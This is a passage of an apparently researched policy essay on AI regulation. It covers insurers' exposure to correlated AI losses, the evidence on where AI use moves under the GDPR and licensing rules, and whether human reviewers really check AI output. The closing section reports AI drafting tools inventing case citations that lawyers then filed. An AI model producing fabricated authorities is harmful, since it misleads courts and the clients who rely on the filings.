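| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of any loss in a year | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Size of the loss when one occurs | Usually $1–3 million | Usually $100 million | $1 billion |
| Chance of 20 years without a claim | Almost none | 82% | 98% |

At a break-even premium of $1,000 per policy, the insurer would need 1,000 years to collect enough to cover the $1 billion loss. It must therefore hold far more capital, buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers), cap its payouts or decline to sell the coverage.

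Sharing one model matters for safety as well as solvency, because the insurer would very probably see no claims in 20 years and so would learn nothing about which precautions work. If faults were independent, it would see about 20 claims in that time and could compare the companies that had them with those that did not.

Real portfolios fall somewhere between these cases, because a fault in a model may cause harm in one product but not in another. But insurers take the danger seriously. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses. Cyber insurers faced a mild version of this in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a firm that models such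 outages, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion and expected insurance to cover 10 to 20 percent of that.

An insurer could spread its policies over several models, as in the table's middle case. To do so, it must know which model each customer depends on, but a customer that buys AI as part of another company's software may not know which one it uses.

### What specialist policies demand

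Businesses that lose AI cover can turn to specialist insurers, and Snape (2026) finds in *Does AI need its own insurance market?* that dedicated policies are becoming more common. Rosanes notes, however, that in August no "admitted" product filled the gap for contractors. An admitted product comes from an insurer that the state licenses and whose policy forms it oversees. When ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber cover.

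The specialists differ widely in how closely they examine a customer's AI. Testudo, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's, covers injury, financial loss, infringement and data leaks caused by generative AI. Big I, the American association of independent insurance agents, reports that Testudo does not require "invasive, time-consuming audits", so a shop with a chatbot can buy cover without much scrutiny. Testudo does not yet insure companies that develop AI models or customise them for sale, although developers have far more influence over how a model behaves.

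The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, combines liability cover with audits and its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. According to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* by BSI, the British standards body, certification involves adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, and an audit of the company's controls, which BSI carries out. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest. His advice matters because a developer may replace the model behind an agent several times between audits.

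Armilla, another specialist backed by Lloyd's insurers, can base payouts on measured performance. When it launched its cover in May 2025, the Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. An insurer must test the chatbot's accuracy before selling such a policy, so the product generates safety information that a general liability policy does not.

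Insurers can also ask questions on the application form. Hopkins, a lawyer at the firm DAC Beachcroft, suggests asking who will check the AI's output and what qualifications they have, what training staff will get, whether clients have agreed to the use of their confidential data, and how the company will protect the system from attack. A company that gives false answers may lose some or all of its cover. The question about checking works as a mild human-presence rule, though naming a checker is easier than making sure that person checks the output.

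### When the insurer uses the AI

Health insurers in the United States use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and therefore whether to pay for it. Rinehart counts seven states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in coverage or reimbursement decisions, and the laws of this kind differ in how much of the decision they reserve:

- California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows AI to assist but lets only a physician or another qualified professional deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.
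- Texas, since September 2025, bars an automated system from making such a denial even in part, and lets the state's insurance commissioner audit how reviewers use these systems.
- Nebraska, since January 2026, says only that AI may not be the sole basis for a denial.
- Arizona, since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually.

Nebraska's wording leaves the most room for software, since a reviewer who starts from the machine's recommendation and adds a reason of her own would probably comply. (How long reviewers spend on a claim is a separate problem.)

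Part of this was already law in California and many other states, which had long reserved medical denials to clinicians to stop insurers' clerks from overruling doctors. Such a rule also keeps software from issuing a denial. California's more useful additions require the tool to consider the patient's own medical history, bar it from relying solely on data about groups, and allow state regulators to inspect it.

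These laws restrict refusals and mostly leave approvals alone, which is sensible because a wrongful refusal can leave a patient untreated, while a wrongful approval mainly costs the insurer money. They also give insurers a slight incentive to pay for cheap treatments, since a refusal takes up a clinician's time and an automatic approval does not.

State laws also leave out many patients. Large employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, and a 1974 federal law generally stops states from regulating those plans. About two-thirds of workers with employer health coverage were in such plans in 2025, according to the health research group KFF.

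State insurance regulators have taken a broader approach through their national association, which issued a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. In it, regulators tell insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems and warn that they may ask to see it. The bulletin relies on existing laws against unfair discrimination and unfair handling of claims, so it is an example of repurposed law. About half the states have adopted it. It moves supervision closer to system oversight, but regulators see what the insurer has written about its system and may never test the system itself.

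### The case for insurers as safety regulators

Some people want insurers to supervise AI. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, cited three historical precedents to Fortune (2025). Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer in response to devastating house fires, the insurance industry helped create the laboratories that test electrical appliances, and car insurers developed crash tests, which Kvist said Toyota does not do itself.

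Insurers pay when something goes wrong, so they have an incentive to find out which precautions work, charge careless customers more and turn away the worst. They can revise their terms at each renewal, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made this argument about insurance in general in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). On the OECD's AI site, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* urges insurers to reward companies that manage AI well instead of excluding AI from coverage.

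Kvist has a business to promote, but his history is broadly right. The house fires and car crashes in his examples are frequent, and most happen independently of one another, so insurers had plenty of claims to learn from. AI insurance mostly lacks this advantage. Insurers also pooled their efforts. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs crash tests, serves car insurers generally. Its July 2026 study compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, so it is already doing for robotaxis something like what Kvist has in mind.

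### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurance is the closest recent precedent for insurers influencing how AI is used, and its record is mixed. For years insurers competed for customers in a growing market and often asked them little about their security. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021), a study by Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan for the British defence think tank RUSI, found that cyber insurance had not yet improved security as much as its supporters had hoped.

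Ransomware then made cyber insurance much less profitable. From about 2020 insurers raised prices sharply and began to require measures such as offline backups and multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Many companies adopted these measures to keep their cover, so insurers can clearly change what customers do. It is harder to say how many attacks this prevented. Companies with good security can get insurance more easily, so simply comparing insured and uninsured companies would overstate the insurers' effect.

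Insurers also learned less from cyberattacks than one might expect. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often direct the investigation after a breach and discourage written reports because these could become evidence in a lawsuit. Insurers may then pay for an investigation without ever seeing a proper account of what went wrong. AI insurers can expect the same problem, because Workday has already used attorney-client privilege to protect its bias tests.

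The lessons may not carry over well either. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells data to underwriters, warns that the ransomware mistakes could be repeated with AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports her figure that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. She has a commercial interest in the finding, but it is plausible, since multi-factor authentication does not stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

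### Abraham and Schwarcz's objection

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that scholars have greatly exaggerated how well insurers regulate their customers. An insurer can make money by predicting losses and charging for them, without reducing them. Studying which precautions work is expensive, and rivals can copy an insurer's published requirements for free. Customers can also leave a strict insurer for one that asks fewer questions. Insurance may even make customers less careful, because the insurer bears part of the cost.

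There is already some evidence of this in the AI insurance market. Insurers that exclude AI don't have to assess it, and Testudo advertises that it requires no audits. Supporters of Kvist's view can reply that a shared standard such as AIUC-1 would spread the cost of testing, as the crash-test institute does for cars, and that strict insurers may attract customers who want a respected certificate. They can add that the state can stop companies from shopping around by making cover compulsory and setting minimum terms, as Britain does for automated cars. But they would then be conceding a good deal, because the legislature would have to decide what insurers must cover and perhaps what they must check.

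### Losses too large to insure

Writers on catastrophic AI risk argue that liability has a more basic weakness. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to avoid harm that would cost many times more. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Insurance raises the amount that can be paid but still caps it. An insurer whose policy pays at most $300 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. It also has no past disasters from which to estimate the odds, and a severe enough catastrophe might leave no one alive to make a claim.

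In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower.

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court could award punitive damages that reflected the larger risk, and the state would require developers to carry insurance against such awards. Insurers would then have a financial stake in near misses, which are likely to be more common than catastrophes. But courts would have to estimate how close a small accident came to catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about such estimates.

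*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Cristian Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure the extreme losses and charge developers a fee based on how risky they are. Trout has also studied nuclear power as a precedent. Private insurers would not fully cover it in the 1950s, and Congress limited the industry's liability in 1957. American operators must now buy $500 million of private cover for each reactor site. If an accident exceeds that amount, they must also contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion.

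Nuclear insurers inspect plants and set premiums partly by their safety records, even though they would pay only a small part of the cost of a severe accident. An insurer whose payout is capped still has a reason to prevent disasters, because the precautions that prevent a $500 million accident often prevent a worse one. But the insurers' engineers work alongside a federal regulator that can refuse to license a reactor or order it to shut down. No American regulator has equivalent statutory powers over frontier models, so if an insurer found a serious problem at an AI developer, it could raise the premium or cancel the policy, but the developer could carry on without the insurance.

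## Evidence on where AI use goes when a rule blocks it

A single case rarely shows whether a rule caused a company to move an AI system, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the rule. Economists address this by comparing many firms that face a rule with similar firms that do not. They have done this for the GDPR in particular, but most of their studies measure how much some activity fell, and few track where it went.

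Blocked use can go to four places:

- Another jurisdiction. The company launches first where the law is lighter, as AI companies did when they delayed European releases.
- Another product label. Examples are Tesla's supervised ride service in California, which runs under an ordinary charter permit, and chatbots sold as wellness products.
- Unlicensed work. Developers and investors put their effort into jobs that anyone may do, such as programming, instead of jobs reserved for licence holders.
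- The inside of a firm. Rio Tinto needs no public railway for its driverless trains, and a company that lets a model draft its own contracts is not practising law for anyone else.

The use may also simply stop. From the outside, that can look the same as a move.

### What managers said they would do

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised survey experiment run in August 2019 on 1,245 American managers in health care, retail and wholesale, or transport, all at businesses with at least 50 employees. Everyone read a paragraph about the benefits of AI. The control group then read about bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of law, while each of the other four groups read about one kind of regulation. The managers then estimated how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year, from zero to "10 or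 more". The average was 3.4.

| What the managers read about | Change in planned AI processes | As a share of the average | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tort, labour and civil rights law | −0.62 | −18% | Yes |
| A general AI law, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act | −0.55 | −16% | Yes |
| California's new privacy law | −0.44 | −13% | Yes |
| Their sector's regulator (FDA, NHTSA or FTC) | −0.39 | −11% | No |

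The first row is the most relevant to incidental regulation. Reminding managers of existing laws that applied to them made them at least as reluctant to adopt AI as telling them about a new AI law did. Lee and colleagues think the managers were unsure how the existing laws would apply to AI, and suggest that clearer rules might therefore increase adoption. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

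The study's better-known conclusion, that sector rules deter firms less than general ones, is weaker than it looks because the gap between the two effects is much smaller than the margin of error on either. The three sector texts also differed greatly in content. For example, transport managers read that NHTSA wanted to remove unnecessary barriers, while retailers read that the FTC would probably make them assess and disclose the effects of their AI systems. In retail, all four texts reduced planned use by 23 to 28 percent, and in transport none had a significant effect. The content of a rule and the industry's existing attitude toward regulators may matter more than whether the rule is general or specific.

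Most of the fall came from firms with revenue below $10 million. The managers did not plan to spend significantly less on AI overall, but those who read about the general law moved about three percentage points of their AI budgets into strategy, mostly from staff training and purchases of vendor products.

Managers' stated intentions are good evidence that they find the law off-putting, but poor evidence of how much AI a law prevents. The managers spent about seven minutes on the survey, and nobody checked what their firms did afterwards. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledges that the survey measured intent and not behaviour, and the journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), has the same design. Existing law also bound the control group,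 so the experiment measured the effect of reminding managers about the law. About three-quarters of the sample said their workplace already used machine learning, although the survey's own introduction put the share of companies using any AI at 47 percent, so the respondents were either unusually keen on AI or defined it unusually broadly.

The survey did not let managers say that they would move a project abroad or relabel it. It is relevant to AI use inside the firm, since most of the processes in question would have been internal. Tort and employment law apply to a company's back office, unlike taxi permits and medical licences, and a reminder of these laws was enough to reduce managers' planned use of AI.

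### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Chappidi and Singh studied decisions that organisations had already made to abandon AI systems. They searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", checked the results, and found 91 abandoned systems from 2016 to 2025. Legal or regulatory concerns contributed to 38 of the 91, or 42 percent (a table in the paper has 37), and ethical concerns contributed to 81. The legal concerns included data protection and laws against discrimination in housing and hiring, so regulations not written for AI contributed to some of the decisions.

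They also surveyed 28 AI practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been. Legal concerns played a part in only one of the 17, a tool to support software engineers, and the person who reported it also ticked every other category of reason. Development problems, such as missing data or poor performance, played a part in 14.

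The repository's 42 percent and the survey's 6 percent differ so much because the researchers found their cases in different ways. The repository collects public controversies. Of the abandoned systems in it, 85 percent were already in use, and critics of a deployed system often say it breaks the law. The survey picked up projects that failed quietly, many of them internal tools that few laws restrict. It also covered only 17 cases, and even if they had been a random sample, which they were not, the true share could be nearly 30 percent.

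Neither source can include projects that nobody proposed. If a hospital never starts a prescribing project because it knows software may not prescribe, there is no abandoned project to record. The paper's figures also include every reason that contributed to a decision, without ranking them, so a system that lost its users, funding and legal cover counts towards all three.

The cases that the researchers excluded are almost more useful for learning where AI goes than the ones they kept. They excluded systems that came back, often in a different place or form. Uber stopped testing automated cars in Tempe, Arizona, where one had killed a pedestrian in 2018, but continued in Pittsburgh. It had been testing there before the crash, so it did not really move. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept selling the rest, which changed what the product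 did, not just its label. Measuring movement would require following all 143 cases that the keyword search found, including those the researchers had good reason to drop.

### Italy's ChatGPT block

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from the four weeks in 2023 when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, including the anonymous browser Tor, increased.

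The effect on output is uncertain, because a later version of the work, with over 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT. The evidence that people worked around the block is more convincing. Individuals moved their use to another jurisdiction, at least on paper, within days and at almost no cost. A hospital or a bank could hardly have told its staff to do the same, so a block like this probably most affects the organisations most inclined to obey it.

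### Investment, apps and data after the GDPR

Other studies of the GDPR cover far more firms but say less about AI, since nearly all their data come from before 2022.

The first study to attract wide notice, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, found a large fall in the number of monthly venture capital deals in EU start-ups within a year of the GDPR taking effect, according to INFORMS, which published the study. The blog Silicon Continent puts the fall at 26.1 percent relative to the United States and 34.2 percent relative to the rest of the world.

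A fall in European deals relative to America can reflect deals that moved as well as deals that were lost. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals a year. If the GDPR kills ten European deals, Europe has 90 against America's 100, a relative fall of 10 percent. If the same ten deals move to America, the count is 90 against 110, a relative fall of 18 percent. A study that measures relative falls therefore cannot distinguish a small move from a larger loss, and it overstates the worldwide loss whenever some deals have moved. If European deals had mostly gone to America, however, the fall measured against America should have been larger than the fall measured against other regions, and it was smaller. This is mild evidence against a simple transfer across the Atlantic, though deals in other regions were rising or falling for their own reasons.

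In a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) measured how the gap between data-heavy and other industries changed in Europe after the GDPR, then subtracted the change in the same gap in America. This triple difference removes anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. Financing rounds with American investors and no EU investor fell by 19.2 percent in Europe's data-heavy industries. An earlier version of the paper, by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), reports that investors turned to ventures nearer home. Those who still invested in Europe relied more on European lead investors, who presumably understood the law better, and this made up for part of the decline.

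The most dramatic and most disputed result comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, in which Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and halved the arrival of new ones. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that the surviving apps became less intrusive, which was the law's purpose.

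A response from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes much of the fall to Google, which announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps that did not meet a new technical minimum. This was the first large removal in the store's ten years. The number of apps began to drop almost two months before the GDPR took effect, by more than 116,000 on the first day of the drop, and Apple's store saw nothing comparable. This is a serious objection to the figure of one third. It is a weaker objection to the figure for new apps, because removing old apps does not by itself stop anyone launching a new one, although the Oxford response argues that Google's stricter reviews and altered search results may have discouraged newcomers too.

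The evidence on data use is better. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than comparable American firms. The researchers estimate that the law raised the cost of using data by 22 percent on average, and by less for larger firms. Total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, depending on the industry, because most firms spend little on data.

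Unlike most of this literature, the study checked whether the missing activity had moved elsewhere, either to another cloud provider or back to firms' own servers. The results barely changed when the researchers dropped firms that used several providers, or when they looked only at start-ups, which seldom own servers. European firms therefore probably kept less data. But the study excludes multinationals, which could most easily have moved the work to an office in another country.

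Firms can also change their methods. Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries by how much data the technology needs. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to EU markets filed more patents for techniques that need little data and fewer for techniques that need a lot. Overall AI patenting in the EU appears to have fallen, and established companies became more dominant. *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, published by the Bay Area Council, a business group, cites a separate estimate of 10.8 percent fewer AI patents in countries under the GDPR. Because Europeans can use AI invented elsewhere, a fall in European patents does not necessarily mean that they use less AI.

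### AI use by occupation

At first sight, usage data support the idea that licensing pushes AI towards unlicensed work. According to Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 36 percent of conversations with Claude and 44 percent of the traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own software. Only about 3 percent of American workers have such jobs. In the company's first report, in February 2025, legal work accounted for about 1 percent of conversations.

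But legal jobs are also only about 1 percent of American employment, so AI use in legal work was not obviously low for the field's size. The ranking also depends on the product. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its consumer users, found that programming accounted for only 4.2 percent of messages. Licensing does not keep AI out of a profession whose members may use it under their own names. In an American Medical Association survey, 66 percent of doctors said they had used AI in their work in 2024, up from 38 percent a year earlier.

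Another problem with the Claude figures is that they group conversations by task, not by who is asking. A tenant's question about an eviction notice and a lawyer's draft of the reply both count as legal work. If licensing rules shifted legal AI use from law firms to people without lawyers, the total for legal work might not change.

Even perfect data would leave the main problem, which is that software differs from licensed work in too many ways at once. Anyone may write a program without a licence. The work is also entirely digital, a programmer can often check the result in seconds by running it, there is a vast amount of public code to train on, and the people who build AI models are programmers themselves. Any one of these could explain why AI spread there first. Comparing kinds of work in pairs helps a little:

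| | Mostly digital | Mostly physical |
|---|---|---|
| Licence usually required | Legal advice, reading medical scans | Plumbing, hairdressing |
| No licence required | Software, marketing copy | Cleaning, warehouse work |

Cleaners need no licence but have little use for a chatbot, so the lack of a licence is not enough to bring AI into a job. The informative comparison is between jobs in the left-hand column, but these also differ in how easily mistakes are spotted. A faulty contract may go unnoticed for years, while a faulty program often crashes. Hard-to-spot mistakes are a reason to license a job, but they also make AI harder to trust, so AI might be slow to enter such jobs even without licensing.

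### Comparing neighbouring states

A better design keeps the task the same and varies only the law. This is possible in the United States because states license different occupations. In *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared employment across state borders and found that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by 17 to 27 percent. Researchers could study AI use the same way.

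Tax preparation would be a good candidate. Oregon requires a state licence to prepare other people's personal tax returns for a fee, and neighbouring Idaho does not. The software, the federal tax code and the difficulty of checking a return are the same on both sides of the border. A researcher would compare AI use among preparers in nearby towns, then subtract the difference between the two states in a job that neither licenses, such as bookkeeping:

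Effect of the licence = (Idaho preparers − Oregon preparers) − (Idaho bookkeepers − Oregon bookkeepers)

In an invented example, 40 percent of Idaho's preparers and 30 percent of Oregon's use AI for most of their returns, while the figures for bookkeepers are 35 and 31 percent. The gap between the states is 10 percentage points for preparers and 4 for bookkeepers, so the licence would account for the remaining 6. The bookkeepers' gap serves as an estimate of the effect of everything else that makes Idaho different, such as younger firms or faster internet connections.

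The double counting from the venture capital studies would return if Oregon residents sent their papers to an AI service in Idaho. The researcher would need to record where the client lives as well as where the preparer works, and could then count the returns that crossed the border to measure how much use had moved. This count would miss some of the movement, because a taxpayer who asks a chatbot at home needs no preparer in either state.

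Comparing the two sides of the border between Oregon and Idaho is hard in practice because few people live along it. Many more live around Portland, just across the river from Washington. Washington does not license tax preparers either, but it has no tax on wages, so the work there is different. Anthropic has published Claude usage by state since September 2025, but state data is too coarse for comparing towns. An AI company could count tax conversations by county without revealing any individual's, and it would also learn how much of its market it was losing because of the licence.

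## Whether a legally required human actually oversees the AI

Many incidental rules in effect require a person to be present or to sign. An inspector can easily establish that a doctor signed a refusal or that a driver sat behind the wheel, but it is much harder to find out whether either was checking anything.

### What the person needs

Suppose a doctor must approve an insurer's decision not to pay for a scan. To oversee that decision properly, she needs five things:

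- Information. She needs the patient's record as well as the software's summary of it. In Utah's prescription trial, the reviewing doctors relied on what the AI had collected.
- Competence. She must know enough medicine to recognise a bad refusal, and preferably something about the mistakes the software tends to make.
- Time. She must be able to open the file and read it.
- Authority. She must be free to approve the scan when the software advises against it.
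- A reason to use that authority. If her employer counts the files she closes each hour and nobody counts her wrong refusals, careful checking only hurts her.

Licensing rules deal mainly with the human reviewer's competence. Article 22 of the GDPR, as courts have applied it, also requires the reviewer to have some real authority. The rules usually leave the reviewer's time and incentives to the employer, who often wants the work done quickly.

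*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that draws on law, psychology and computer science, argues that oversight works only if the person, the technology and the organisation all suit the task, and that even then it cannot address every risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 for autonomous weapons. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A signature identifies a person for investigators, but it meets the test only if that person knew what the system was doing.

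### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors against it. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

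In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors offered flawed AI advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for those offered sound advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. About 70 percent of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

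The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show that flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated study of 223 health professionals, did have a baseline. Wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below that baseline, and correct advice made a right decision far more likely.

Experience helps, though not enough. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the results:

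| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Real products are wrong much less often than the one in the experiment, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. The experiment is good evidence that experts follow bad advice, but it doesn't show how often they do so at work.

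An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without the prompts to 39 percent with them, even though they still had every image.

In another experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors did about as badly when researchers attributed the same wrong advice to a human expert instead of an AI. A second human opinion therefore doesn't solve the problem if the checker hears it before forming her own.

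The evidence in favour of doctors working with AI comes from larger trials. A Swedish trial randomised more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two people read each scan, or to screening with AI support. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary screening, and required 44 percent less reading work. No more cancers surfaced between screening rounds than with ordinary screening. In ordinary consultations studied in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could hardly distinguish the notes of specialists who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot, but does not show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

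Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when the doctor can easily check its output. A doctor can look again at a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. It would explain why screening improved while the written cases went badly.

### Losing the skill to check

A checker also needs to stay good at the job. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

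The study could not rule out other causes, such as a change in which patients had an unassisted examination. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI and 27.2 percent after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. Afterwards, their rate was about the same as before the AI, once adjusted for differences between patients.

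The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian study did not count the smallest growths, which account for part of the gain from AI. Its experienced doctors also did no better with the AI, so they may not have come to rely on it. The ranges of plausible effects in the two studies overlap. Skill loss is a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it in medicine comes mostly from one study.

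### People who watch cars drive themselves

The driver of a Level 2 car can see the road, has full authority over the car and has a strong reason to pay attention, since her own safety depends on it. But she has almost nothing to do when the system rarely makes mistakes, and people are bad at watching for rare events.

In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot drove more than 12,000 miles with it switched on. The cars issued 3,858 warnings to pay attention, roughly one every three miles. With practice, the drivers learned to do other things between warnings, so responding to the warnings did not mean they were watching the road.

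NHTSA found signs of the same problem when it closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. In more than half of the 109 crashes for which it had enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, long enough for an attentive driver to brake. These figures cover only crashes, and nobody knows how many supervision prevents, because a driver who prevents one usually leaves no record.

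### Three hundred thousand denials

In 2023 ProPublica reported that the American insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to flag tests and treatments that the company did not accept for a patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims* (Becker's). That is about 100 hours of work. At five minutes a claim, it would have taken 25,000 hours, which would need more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. A lawsuit alleges that a single medical director rejected 60,000 claims in one month (Axios, *AI lawsuits spread to health*, 2023). Even if she had done nothing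 else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Cigna called PxDx a simple tool to speed up payments to doctors and said the press had grossly mischaracterised it. It also said the lawsuits misunderstood how and when it used the process, and a judge later gave it a partial win, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Axios reported that about 80 percent of the denials customers appealed were overturned. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials was probably lower.

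PxDx was a fairly simple matching program, so bulk sign-off does not require sophisticated AI. Perhaps a doctor could add little to a decision that followed mechanically from a list. If so, it would have been more useful to check the list itself, which one panel could review properly, than 300,000 files that nobody had time to open.

The plaintiffs say that the law already required Cigna to review claims individually. If they are right, repeating that requirement in newer state laws on coverage decisions will achieve little. A regulator could ask insurers to report how long reviewers have each file open and how often they reject the software's recommendation. Both numbers are easy to collect, and a review time of 1.2 seconds would have stood out.

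### Invented citations

A lawyer who files a brief drafted by AI usually has all five things on the list. She can look up any case it cites, has trained for years to read cases, can delete whatever she likes, and normally has at least a few minutes to check a citation. She also risks her licence if she doesn't check.

Lawyers have still filed many citations that AI invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October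 (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Many entries in the database record only a warning. On October 12, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. Where the court had ordered a payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient had they admitted using AI when they first corrected the filing.

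The threat of punishment did not prevent the errors. A New York judge fined two lawyers in a much-publicised case in 2023, yet Vaquill's count of entries for American lawyers rose from 4 that year to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Lawyers were also using AI far more, so the error rate among briefs that used it may have fallen, but nobody knows how many briefs contain AI research.

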